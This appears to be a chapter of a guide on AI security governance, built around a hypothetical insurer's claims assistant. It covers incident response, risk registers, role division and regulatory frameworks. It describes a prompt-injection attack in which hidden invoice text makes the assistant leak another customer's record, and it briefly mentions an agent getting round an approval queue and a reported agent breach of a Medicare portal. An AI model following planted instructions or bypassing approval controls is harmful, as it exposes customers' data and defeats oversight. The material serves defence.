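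If the security team sets up logging without the AI team, it might keep all the text indefinitely but omit the model version. An AI team that logs only to check quality might save a random 1% of conversations, so the log would have a 99% chance of missing a single malicious email.

### Who receives which alert

The teams should decide in advance where each alert goes:

| Alert | Goes first to | What the other team adds |
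|---|---|---|
| The lookup tool refuses several requests for other customers' records | Security team | The AI team checks whether ordinary emails could have caused them |
| The assistant opens two customers' records for one email | Both | The security team looks for an attacker while the AI team reruns the email |
| Wrong answers about cover increase after a model update | AI team | The security team checks for changes to the documents the assistant reads |
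| The number of lookups or the supplier's bill suddenly rises | Both | The AI team knows about storms and new features, and the security team can trace the requests |
| Someone uses the assistant's account from an unknown computer | Security team | The AI team lists what that account can change |
| Someone edits the standing instructions without approval | Both | The security team traces the login, and the AI team compares the two versions |

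Security teams are more likely than AI teams to have someone on duty at night. An alert that goes only to the AI team on a Friday evening could go unread until Monday, while the assistant keeps answering emails. So at least one person on duty needs permission to stop its outgoing email.

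## Responding when an AI system is attacked

Suppose that at 7:40 on Saturday 14 November an alert goes off at the insurer. While answering one email, the claims assistant has opened two customers' records. The insurer has not yet restricted the lookup tool to the sender's own records, and the reply has already gone out with somebody else's medical report in it. The insurer now faces a series of decisions:

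| Step | Decision | Evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Does this need attention now? | The alert, the email and the reply | Security team, or a customer who complains |
| Triage | Is it an attack, misuse or a malfunction? | Repeat runs of the email, recent changes, the sender's other messages | AI team for the runs, security team for the sender |
| Containment | What should the assistant stop doing, and for whom? | What it can reach, and what staff can do by hand | Both teams and the claims manager |
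| Evidence | What must the teams save before changing anything? | Versions, inputs, tool calls and the supplier's logs | Both teams and the supplier |
| Repair | Which part failed? | The cause, confirmed by tests | Whoever runs that part |
| Return to service | Can the assistant send email again? | Security tests and tests of ordinary work | Both teams |
| Notification | Whom to tell, and when? | A list of exposed records and their owners | Security team, claims staff and lawyers |

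The steps overlap in practice. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025) is the third revision of NIST's incident response guidelines, SP 800-61. It explains that the 2012 edition treated response as a separate job for a separate team, because most incidents were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the revision spreads the work across all six functions of the CSF. It mentions AI only in a list of other risks that should inform decisions during an incident, and leaves organisations to work out the parts specific to AI.

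### Stopping the harm before finding the cause

At 7:40 the analyst on duty can't know why the record leaked, but can decide whether the assistant may keep sending email. If it answers 400 emails on a normal Saturday and an employee can check 40 drafts an hour, holding every reply for approval takes ten hours of work, which is acceptable to prevent a second leak. The decision would be harder after a storm, when four times as many emails would take 40 hours to check.

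Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leaders may reserve the authority to shut down critical services. The insurer would be wise not to count a pause in outgoing email as a shutdown, because the analyst might then spend the morning trying to reach an executive for approval.

### Telling an attack from misuse or malfunction

In an attack, someone makes the system leak, corrupt or lose something. In misuse, someone uses a working system for a harmful purpose, as when an adjuster has the assistant look up a former partner's claim. In a malfunction, the system fails without anybody's help. The teams could work through these questions in order:

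1. Can the assistant still repeat the harm? If so, remove that ability first.
2. Has information leaked, has somebody altered data, or has a service stopped? If so, open a security incident, even if it looks like an accident. If not, the AI team leads.
3. What changed recently? If an approved change reproduces the fault, a malfunction is likely. An unapproved change suggests an intruder.
4. Whose account made the request? If it belongs to an employee who made the request knowingly, this is probably misuse. If the employee knows nothing about it, someone may have stolen the password.
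5. Does the fault depend on text that has no place in an ordinary request? Remove the text, run both versions many times and compare.
6. Is the cause of a security incident still unknown after, say, four hours? Treat it as an attack until there is evidence of something else.

In this case the AI team finds hidden text in an attached invoice. It runs the email through the same version of the system 200 times, and the assistant leaks a record in nine of those runs. Without the hidden text, 200 runs produce no leaks. If the true leak rate were 4.5% even without the text, the chance of seeing no leaks in 200 runs would be about 1 in 10,000. Meanwhile, the security team finds that the same address has sent 31 similar messages since Thursday.

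The comparison would not catch every attacker. Someone who noticed that the lookup tool searches by surname could write in under a victim's surname. There would be no planted text to remove, and the AI team would see what looked like an ordinary mix-up. Only the sender's other messages might reveal the attack.

The sixth question applies only to cases that passed the second, so a wrong answer about flood cover, for example, would not start a search for an intruder. This limit follows advice from Nelson and colleagues to consider known false alarms before declaring an incident. It also addresses the objection that AI systems produce odd results all the time and a security team can't investigate each one.

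Agents can also do damage on their own initiative. In their October 2026 advice, NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. If the assistant followed a planted instruction, the agencies count its actions as instructed by the attacker and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. But if the assistant had found a way round the approval queue to clear a backlog, the insurer would have a control incident with no attacker involved. The agencies also ask organisations to set criteria for near-misses, which in the insurer's case might include a failed attempt to get round the queue.

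### Containment when no computer is infected

Nelson and colleagues' examples of automatic containment include quarantining malware and moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. Neither would help here, because the attacker installed nothing. Disabling the assistant's account would work, but it would also stop every legitimate reply. Responders usually have narrower options with an AI system.

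The security team can withdraw the assistant's access to customer records and still let it explain how to file a claim. The team has to make this change in the access rules, not in the standing instructions.

**Reducing autonomy.** The assistant keeps its tools but only drafts replies, and employees send them. This protects customers only if employees check that every name and policy number in a draft belongs to the customer receiving it. An employee who reads mainly for tone may not check this.

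**Restoring an earlier model** helps if an update introduced the fault. It could make matters worse if the attack used a planted instruction, because the older version may be less resistant to such attacks. The supplier may also have withdrawn that version. The insurer can more easily restore earlier standing instructions, because it keeps those itself.

If an attacker has planted text in a document that the assistant looks up, the AI team has to remove the document and any copies in the search index and the assistant's saved memory. Blocking the sender doesn't help, because the assistant can retrieve the text again when the next customer asks a question.

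NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and building software to carry out those responses automatically. The insurer could have the assistant switch from sending replies to drafting them whenever it opens two records for one email. But a stranger who discovered this could trigger the switch on purpose and leave the claims staff with too many drafts to handle. It seems better to hold back replies only to the sender of that email at first, and to switch to drafts for everyone only if emails from several senders cause the same problem.

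Responders may also have reason to let the attacker continue under observation. Nelson and colleagues describe redirecting an attacker to an isolated environment, but warn that delaying containment can be dangerous and that the legal department should discuss the plan first. If the insurer's testers built a copy of the assistant with invented customers, the insurer already has a suitable environment. It could send emails from the suspicious address there without delaying its protection of the live system.

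### Saving evidence and finding other victims

Before rewording the standing instructions, the AI team needs a copy of the system as it was at 7:40, including the model version, instructions, tools and documents. Without that copy, nobody will be able to repeat the leak. The security team stops the scheduled deletion of the full-text log. Someone asks the supplier to keep its logs and to confirm whether the model changed that week.

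Nelson and colleagues say that not every incident needs formal custody records, which list everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. They advise considering the possibility of prosecution and the cost of keeping the data. Evidence from an attack on an AI system carries an added hazard because it includes the attacker's instruction. If an analyst pastes the log into an AI assistant that can read company email and asks for a summary, that assistant may follow the instruction too, a risk that a plain text search avoids.

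Nelson and colleagues also warn that a superficial search for other victims can let an incident continue unnoticed elsewhere. So the security team searches the past year's tool calls for every email that caused the assistant to open two records. Claims staff can recognise the many innocent matches, such as a married couple asking about both their policies, but three matches are not innocent. The oldest dates from 2 September, 73 days earlier. Because the insurer deletes full text after 60 days, it knows whose record the assistant opened but not what the reply contained, so the prudent course is to assume that the record leaked.

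### Why a backup may still contain poisoned data

Restoring a backup removes only damage that happened after the backup was made. Suppose that on the same Saturday the insurer discovers a fake firm on its list of approved repairers, and the edit history shows that someone added it on 3 July. The insurer keeps daily backups for 90 days, so the oldest is from mid-August and all of them contain the fake firm.

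The usual checks would probably miss the fake firm in the insurer's backup. Nelson and colleagues recommend examining backups for signs of compromise, corrupted files and other integrity problems before using them. Poisoned data is an integrity problem, but the fake firm is a properly formatted line in a working file, so a virus scan would find nothing. A check that the file hasn't changed since the backup would pass, because the fake entry was already there. To find it, an employee has to confirm whether the firm exists.

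Restoring a poisoned file does not remove copies of its data or undo its effects on other systems. The assistant's search index may hold its own copy of the list, and the fraud model may have trained on the firm's invoices that the insurer paid. The teams need to work out when the poisoning began, restore a version of the list from before then, and reapply the legitimate changes made since. Then the AI team rebuilds the index and retrains the fraud model without the firm's invoices.

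Models can be harder to restore than lists. If a fraud ring has been filing false claims for two years, every version of the fraud model from those years may have learned from some of them. A version from before the scheme would not have been trained on newer kinds of fraud, and retraining works only if someone can identify the false claims. Until then, the insurer could have people review every invoice from the suspect firm, regardless of the model's output.

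The insurer could easily prevent some of this trouble by keeping every version of its list of repair firms indefinitely. It can't keep daily copies of its whole claims database for years, but the list takes up almost no space.

### Returning to service

The repair for the email leak is to restrict the lookup tool to the sender's records. The AI team then sends the attacker's email through the repaired system another 200 times. The model may still request the wrong record in about nine of those runs. The repair has worked if the tool blocks every such request, even though the model is as vulnerable as before. The AI team also repeats its tests of ordinary questions, since the new restriction could block a father's question about a policy that covers his daughter.

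Nelson and colleagues distinguish between workarounds that staff must remove within hours, workarounds that can last a couple of weeks, and permanent solutions. Having employees approve drafts belongs in the second group. Without an end date, employees may go on approving drafts they no longer read. The insurer could keep the approval step for two weeks after the repair, then let the assistant send routine replies without approval while someone monitors refused lookups. Nelson and colleagues recommend closing the incident once it meets set criteria and writing a report on what happened and what the organisation learned.

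### Whom to tell, and when

SP 800-61 lists four purposes for incident communication: coordinating with those who are helping, formally notifying those affected, answering the public, and sharing information that helps others defend themselves. The insurer coordinates with its supplier, notifies the customers whose records leaked and any regulator the law requires it to tell, and prepares an answer for journalists. It could also describe the hidden text to other insurers without including anyone's medical report.

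CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) guides AI companies and organisations that use AI in voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners. SP 800-61 is broader and helps an organisation plan its whole response. The playbook complements an incident plan but can't replace one, because reporting an attack to CISA would not stop further attacks.

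*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for developers of advanced AI, makes a similar distinction. It warns against assuming that a duty to report incidents gives anyone the ability to respond to them, and against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. FMF's members could be subject to such deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones, but the concern is reasonable. The insurer knows of one victim on Saturday morning and may know of four by Monday. An early notice that lists what is still unknown, followed by corrections, would address most of this concern.

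The opposite problem, late notice, can do more harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September. The gap was at least 63 days, so an organisation that deleted its full-text logs after 60 days, as the insurer does, would have lost the text of the requests before it knew of the breach. The organisation that holds the data can't save evidence, look for other intrusions or warn the people affected until someone tells it about the breach. The agencies' advice of October 2026 includes separate practices for coordinating with affected parties and for notifying government.

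### NIST's workshop and the two kinds of incident

NIST has begun to consider how AI changes incident response. Its workshop on 14 May 2026 brought together people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. According to NIST, the speakers came from organisations including CrowdStrike, Amazon Web Services, Google, the AI Incident Database and Japan's AI Safety Institute. A panel on roles in incidents involving AI agents included people from Hugging Face, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance.

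*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presents NIST's proposal to divide AI incidents into two categories. In "AI under attack", an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, for example by prompt injection, poisoning or model theft. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the use or failure of AI "aside from compromise of security properties", such as when AI helps a criminal or fails dangerously in a power grid. In separate workstreams, NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks and to produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where these threaten national security or public safety.

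Separating attacks from malfunctions makes sense for the people who write guidance, because only an attack calls for a search for the attacker. It is less helpful to responders who don't yet know which category applies. Some cases also fit neither category well. When the assistant confuses two customers with the same name and leaks a record, there is no adversary, so the case is not an AI system under attack. But confidentiality has been lost, which seems to exclude it from the other category as well. The working definition of an attack that Raunak and Cihon borrow from the CISA playbook would cover the mix-up, because it requires only that something jeopardise confidentiality "without lawful authority". NIST could settle the matter by stating that an accidental leak belongs in both categories.

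In November 2026 NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621. It identifies future work that includes an update of SP 800-61, new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, better monitoring and evidence collection, and more information sharing. This list is a fairly good indication of where participants found gaps. NIST also intends to clarify how developers, deployers and users should coordinate and who is responsible for what, which would help the insurer waiting for its supplier to say whether the model changed on Friday night.

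How much SP 800-61 should change is still undecided. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes several roles AI can play in an incident. It can be the target, deceive people (for instance, by writing more convincing phishing emails), or make either attackers or defenders more effective. Nelson asked workshop participants which real incidents justified new guidance, and what advice would suit an organisation that was attacked with AI but did not use AI itself.

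### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* dates the start of the attack to June, citing the company's initial report of 3 November. The attackers first got into two engineers' computers through a sham job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. They then withdrew the money through a third engineer's computer. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools among the means of attack.

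Binance's first public explanation was much simpler. Its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October suggested that an attacker had compromised one engineer's laptop, gained access to a service and used it to submit unauthorised withdrawals. It didn't mention AI. The company labelled this an initial finding, and four days later the account included several engineers and months of preparation. An insurer that stopped investigating after finding the first compromised laptop could miss just as much of an attack.

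Binance contained the attack by conventional means. It suspended deposits and withdrawals, revoked the affected address's authorisation, and worked with partners to freeze about $3 billion of the stolen assets. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (2026) reported that the company later rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials. According to Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026), Binance had by then replaced 98% of the affected assets with its own funds, so this figure does not measure how much it recovered from the thieves.

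The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking operation, for the theft from Binance. Accounts differ on how much the theft depended on AI. In the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from a description. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives AI a much smaller part. He told The Jerusalem Post that on 20 October the attacker used an internal AI tool as part of reaching two more engineers' computers. He described everything else, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, as classic technique, and said "none of it required a model".

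Segal's account fits the known steps better, but it leaves open which tool the attacker used, what the tool could access and whether the attacker could have reached those two computers without it. It is also unclear whether the attacker planted an instruction for the tool to find or logged in with stolen credentials and typed a request. A planted instruction would make the tool itself a target and put the case in NIST's category of AI under attack. With a stolen login, the tool may have worked as designed while serving an unauthorized user. The repairs would also differ, because a new password would not protect the tool from planted instructions.

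Segal also pointed out that the first sign of such an attack may come late, because an employee who ran a suspicious file during a job interview has to admit to looking for another job to report it. Segal did not know whether this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who come forward. The same promise could help with the insurer's adjusters who paste medical reports into an unapproved chatbot, since they have a similar reason to keep quiet.

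## Dividing responsibility inside an organisation

The analyst on duty on the Saturday of the leak would have had to phone an executive before pausing the assistant's email, unless the insurer had already decided who had that authority. The insurer also has to decide who may change the standing instructions and who may accept the risk that a record will leak. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile and its AI RMF both call for clear roles but do not specify who should have them.

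### Doing the work and answering for it

Organisations often separate four kinds of involvement in a task. Managers call a table of these roles a RACI chart, for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. "Responsible" here means only doing the work. One accountable person makes the final decision and answers for the result. Those consulted give advice before the decision, and those informed only need to hear about it.

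When the insurer restricts the lookup tool to the sender's records, a programmer makes the change and the CISO is accountable for it. Claims staff advise on which records the assistant needs, and phone staff hear about the change before customers ask about it. If the CISO and the head of AI were both accountable, each could assume the other had checked the programmer's work.

### Four ways to assign AI security

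Suppose the claims department wants the assistant to be able to change the bank account that the insurer pays a claim into. Customers would no longer wait two days for an employee to do it, but a criminal who fooled the assistant could redirect payments. Who decides whether to allow this depends on how the insurer divides responsibility.

If the CISO owns AI security, the security team works out how a thief could abuse the new tool, the AI team tests it, and the CISO approves or refuses it. The security team already has access logs, experience with criminals and probably someone on duty at night. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) describes CISOs as emerging leaders of AI governance as a whole, though IANS advises security executives and so has an interest in that conclusion. However, a security team may overlook AI risks that involve no attacker, such as unfair refusals. A CISO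 who would be blamed for a theft but get no credit for faster payments also has a reason to refuse the tool.

A chief AI officer or AI governance office would ask the CISO for an opinion, compare the request with other AI projects and then decide. This makes one office responsible for fairness and accuracy as well as security. US federal agencies have such officers. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run, told every agency in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) to name a chief AI officer to "champion their agency's AI goals". The agency head may give the job to an existing official, such as the chief information officer (CIO).

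A champion is an awkward choice for the final decision on security. MeriTalk reports that a White House fact sheet recast the chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An advocate for the payment tool would then be judging the objections to it. OMB limits this danger by leaving all officials the authority they have under other laws and policies, so an agency's CISO gives up nothing to the chief AI officer. It also wants agency heads to be able to delegate the acceptance of AI risks to suitable officials, and asks agencies to adapt their procedures for authorising information systems where AI requires it. A new system may therefore need one official to accept its AI risks and another to authorise it on security grounds. That is a sound division only if the two officials see the same test results. (Some of these officers may also get a new title, since DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026),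 in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report that the department's instruction covers official titles.)

With a committee, the request waits for the next meeting, where people from claims, AI, security, law and finance discuss it. Large federal agencies have similar committees. The law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, says they had 90 days to convene AI governance boards with members from IT, cybersecurity, data and budget. OODA Loop's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* adds that the chair must be at the level of deputy secretary, usually an agency's second-highest post.

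A committee brings together knowledge that neither team has alone. Someone from finance might point out that the two-day wait gives the fraud checks time to run. But a committee cannot respond to an alert on a Saturday morning, and if the tool it approved later pays a thief, each member can blame the others. The consultancy Deloitte asks, "When everyone owns AI, who owns the risk and the outcome?" Having a senior chair make the final decision solves most of the problem, because the other members then only advise.

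Finally, the head of claims could decide, within rules written by a central office. Under those rules, a department might be able to approve a tool that only reads policy documents, but need the CISO's agreement for one that moves money. The head of claims knows what faster payments are worth and will have to face any customers who lose money. This arrangement also keeps requests from piling up in one office. But a manager with a target for faster payments has a reason to describe a risky tool as routine, and some departments will have nobody who can tell whether it is.

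This last arrangement seems best for the insurer, provided that the CISO can refuse or stop anything that exposes records or payments. A firm with one security specialist and no AI team has little choice among the four arrangements. It most needs somebody else, perhaps from outside, to review its riskiest decisions.

### A responsibility table for the claims assistant

Under that arrangement, the insurer could divide the work on the assistant like this:

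| Task | Accountable | Does the work | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the launch and accept the remaining risk | Head of claims | Both teams prepare the evidence | CISO, head of AI, privacy officer | Internal auditors |
| Limit the records and tools the assistant can use | CISO | Security engineers | AI team, claims staff | Head of claims |
| Change the standing instructions | Head of AI | AI team | Claims staff, security team | Analysts on duty |
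| Test resistance to attacks | CISO | Red team | AI team | Head of claims |
| Test answers to ordinary questions | Head of AI | AI evaluators | Claims staff | Head of claims |
| Pause outgoing email | CISO | Analyst on duty | Nobody beforehand | Head of claims, AI team |
| Restart outgoing email | Head of claims | AI team | CISO, head of AI | Claims staff |
| Notify customers of a leak | Privacy officer | Claims staff | Lawyers, security team | Chief executive |

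The two hardest entries are approving the launch and pausing the email.

Three people could reasonably be given the power to approve the launch. The CISO understands the attacks and the head of AI understands the system, but in the table the decision belongs to the head of claims, who gains from the assistant and can change how the department uses it, for example by having employees send the replies. However, a leaked medical report harms customers more than the claims department, so the head of claims may accept too much risk. The insurer's board could therefore rule out some risks in advance, such as any setting that lets the lookup tool open a stranger's record. The CISO and the head of AI could also each sign a statement of what the tests found. If either objects to the launch, the chief executive decides in writing.

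Pausing the email has the opposite problem. The analyst can't wait for the head of claims to approve the pause while records may be leaking, even though it may seem fair to let the head of claims decide, since claims staff have to check the drafts. Many organisations do not seem to have settled this. In a poll described in ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer.

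Under the division in the table, the analyst can pause the system immediately, and the CISO is accountable for that decision afterwards. A CISO whose own staff do none of the extra work a pause creates might allow too many, so the two executives should review every pause. Restarting the system means accepting the risk again, so that decision returns to the head of claims, who first needs passing results from both teams' tests.

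### The three lines model

A responsibility table shows who does each task, but not who checks that it was done. Banks and insurers commonly organise the checking in three lines. The people who run a system manage its risks from day to day. A separate risk office sets rules and checks that those people follow them. Internal auditors, who report to the board, examine the work of both groups.

At the insurer, the claims department and the AI team run the assistant. The risk office writes the rule that no AI system may open a stranger's record, and each month it samples the assistant's tool calls to check whether the assistant followed the rule. The auditors check whether the risk office took the samples and whether they were large enough to reveal rare faults. A sample of 50 calls would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 calls.

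The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has standards that set out separate roles for front line units, independent risk management and internal audit at certain large banks (OCC, 2023). Banking Exchange's *OCC to raise large bank bar* reports that the original proposal also restricted delegation of these roles.

The CISO's role doesn't fit the model well, because a security team usually writes the security policy and also runs the filters and access controls. If the same engineers set and check the lookup tool's limits, they are reviewing their own work. The insurer could give the checking to someone who reports to the risk office, or have the auditors review those limits more often than others.

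The model has critics in banking. Open Banker's *Good Intentions — Bad Results*, an opinion piece, argues that it led banks and their supervisors to concentrate on process, such as keeping near-transcripts of committee meetings and logs to prove that somebody had challenged a decision. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also an opinion piece, notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit before both companies collapsed in accounting scandals. WorldCom is an odd example, since its internal auditors uncovered the fraud. They did so by examining transactions rather than checking whether forms were complete. The insurer's auditors could take a similar approach and test the assistant by emailing it under an invented customer's name.

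Risk managers warn that US supervisors are leaving more of their own work to banks' auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence (Xiao, 2026, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*).

Internal checks also matter more when the government prefers not to regulate AI developers. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House announced an accord with the industry on 29 September 2026, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

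### How the OCC examines banks' use of AI

The most detailed recent official account of these roles is a framework for bank examiners, which the OCC published on 4 November 2026 with a short bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC doesn't supervise the insurer, but many banks run assistants very similar to the insurer's.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may use it to decide what to look at, and should adapt the examination to a bank's size and to how much is at stake. A bank that knows what an examiner may ask will probably prepare an answer. The law firm Morrison Foerster makes a milder point in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*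 (2026), writing that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. AI can add to risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, and banks should manage its contribution as part of those. On this view, an AI office should not keep a private list of risks, though a bank may still have reason to keep the office, since its staff may be the only people who understand how the assistant works.

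Under the framework, the strength of controls depends on the possible consequences of a failure or misuse, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By this reasoning, the claims assistant would need stronger controls once it could change bank account details, even if the insurer kept the same model. The OCC suggests tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation for such cases.

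The sixteen components are grouped under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Four components deal most directly with how responsibility is divided. The last column gives invented examples of questions an examiner might ask if the insurer were a bank.

| Component | What the framework covers | A question for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | The board and senior managers may name accountable executives and an owner for each use, keep a complete inventory, and decide who approves a system at each important stage | Who approved the payment tool, and did that person see the results of the attack tests? |
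| Cybersecurity | Controls may extend to access rights, the integrity of data and models, monitoring, incident response and recovery. An agent's permissions and tools may count as part of what an attacker can target | Who noticed that the assistant could open every customer's record? |
| Testing | The range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how much is at stake | Did anyone outside the AI team repeat the tests after the last model update? |
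| Internal audit and independent challenge | Part of assurance, which is about evidence that controls go on working | Can the auditors show a case in which they disagreed with the claims department and something changed? |

Cybersecurity appears under both control and resilience, so an examiner who follows the framework would ask the CISO about recovery as well as prevention. Morrison Foerster also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. This distinction would help the insurer. An analyst who is allowed to pause the email but has no way to do so is not on the loop.

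The framework includes a role for an accountable executive but doesn't specify whether that should be the CISO, a chief AI officer or the head of a business unit, and this is the question the insurer most needs help with. Leaving it open is probably right for a document that applies to both small community banks and very large ones. However, a bank could then answer the governance question by naming an executive who has no power to change the assistant's access.

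A bank may also need to follow two documents for similar systems. In April, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued *Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced older guidance on checking the models that banks rely on. The OCC says the guidance's principles apply to AI that neither generates content nor acts as an agent. If the insurer were a bank, its damage-photo model would come under the April guidance and its assistant mainly under the November framework. American Banker argued that leaving generative AI out of the April guidance did not stop examiners from asking how a bank challenges its own use of the technology, and the November framework shows that this was correct.

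### One risk register for both teams

A risk register is a list of risks, each with an owner, an estimate of its likelihood and impact, and a decision about what to do. If the security and AI teams keep separate registers, some risks will appear in both and others in neither.

Suppose the security team's risk register lists "data leak through prompt injection". The team expects one such leak every five years, at a cost of $600,000, which averages $120,000 a year. The AI team's register lists "assistant reveals another customer's data". That team expects one leak every four years from any cause, at the same cost, which averages $150,000 a year. The total expected loss is $150,000 a year, because the AI team's estimate already includes the attacks. An executive who adds the two estimates counts the attacks twice and gets $270,000.

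It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and omit a risk. If the AI team had left leaks to the security team, the executive would see only $120,000. The other $30,000, from leaks that occur when the assistant confuses two customers, would not be in anyone's register.

A shared entry lists each cause once:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant sends one customer's record to someone else |
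| Owner | Head of claims |
| Leaks from planted instructions | 0.20 a year |
| Leaks from mix-ups between customers | 0.05 a year |
| Cost of one leak | $600,000 |
| Expected cost now | 0.25 × $600,000 = $150,000 a year |
| Response | Restrict the lookup tool to the sender's records, for $40,000. The CISO is accountable. |
| Expected leaks afterwards | 0.02 from planted instructions and 0.01 from mix-ups |
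| Expected cost afterwards | 0.03 × $600,000 = $18,000 a year |

The restriction saves $132,000 a year and pays for itself in about four months. The shared entry also prevents the teams from counting the same benefit twice. For example, the AI team might propose a filter that costs $50,000 a year and would halve the leaks from planted instructions. Against the original risk, the filter would save $60,000 a year and look worthwhile, but once the insurer has restricted the lookup tool, it would save only $6,000 a year.

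These figures are guesses, and the teams should record who made each one and how uncertain it is. The $150,000 is also only an average. Most years would cost nothing, but a year in which several records leaked could cost far more than $600,000.

NIST's draft SP 800-221 revision 1, written by Witte and open for comment until 7 December 2026, applies the same idea to a whole enterprise. The registers of individual systems and departments feed into an enterprise risk profile, the summary that executives use to compare risks. For that to work, the entries have to use common units, which NIST calls normalising. If a claims manager rates one risk "high" and a security analyst rates another 7 out of 10, executives cannot add the two together. The draft allows several ways of quantifying risk and also covers using a register to decide which staff to hire or train.

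Witte writes that cybersecurity governance should be central to all risk management activities. This works for the leak, but a register organised around security could easily omit the risk that the assistant treats one district unfairly. The insurer can avoid this by requiring both teams to approve the whole register, including risks that only one team has to act on.

### Running ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 together

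Many organisations already manage information security under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the equivalent for AI. An outside body can certify an organisation against either one.

The two are easy to combine because their main clauses have the same seven headings: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An insurer with a 27001 certificate could add 42001 like this:

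1. Extend the existing description of what the management system covers to include the claims assistant and the fraud model.
2. Keep one procedure for controlling documents, one training plan and one list of faults to correct.
3. Add an assessment of how each AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The security standard has no equivalent, and this is where unfair refusals would come up.
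4. Choose controls from both standards. The 2022 edition of 27001 lists 93 and 42001 lists 38. Each standard requires its own statement of which controls the organisation uses and why.
5. Run one programme of internal audits and one regular review by senior managers, with people present who understand both subjects.

The restricted lookup tool can serve as evidence under both standards, so the teams don't have to document it twice. A certificate shows that an organisation has a working system for managing risks, but not that the assistant resists planted instructions. It may also cover only part of the business, so a customer who sees the insurer's 42001 certificate should ask whether it covers the claims department.

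### Who owns AI security in practice

Survey results differ widely, partly because their questions differ. ISACA, an association for IT audit, security and governance professionals, asked in 2026 who would be ultimately responsible for AI. A survey for the security company Acuvity, reported by Security Magazine, covered who leads AI security.

| Answer | Ultimate responsibility for AI (ISACA) | Leads AI security (Acuvity) |
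|---|---|---|
| Board or executives | 28% | – |
| CIO (ISACA's figure includes the chief technology officer) | 18% | 29% |
| Chief data officer | – | 17% |
| Infrastructure teams | – | 15% |
| CISO | 13% | 14.5% |
| Don't know | 20% | – |

The CISO's share is almost the same in both results, but they measure different things, because a company could put its CIO in charge of AI security and still hold the board ultimately responsible. Even so, neither result fits well with IANS's view that CISOs are emerging as the leaders of AI governance. The more worrying figure is probably that one person in five in the ISACA poll did not know who was responsible.

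BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports on an earlier survey, which was about teams rather than leaders. It found that 10% of companies had a dedicated AI security team, and that existing IT or security teams did the work in most of the others. Only 28% of companies had carried out a full security assessment specific to AI. A company without a dedicated team isn't necessarily worse off, since its existing team may know the rest of its systems better.

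The closest thing to evidence about results is a survey of 113 CISOs from April and May 2026 (Security Today, 2026). Of the optimistic CISOs, 74% said their organisation had clearly defined who owned AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to control the AI security budget (81%, compared with about half of the pessimists). CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with the least mature programmes.

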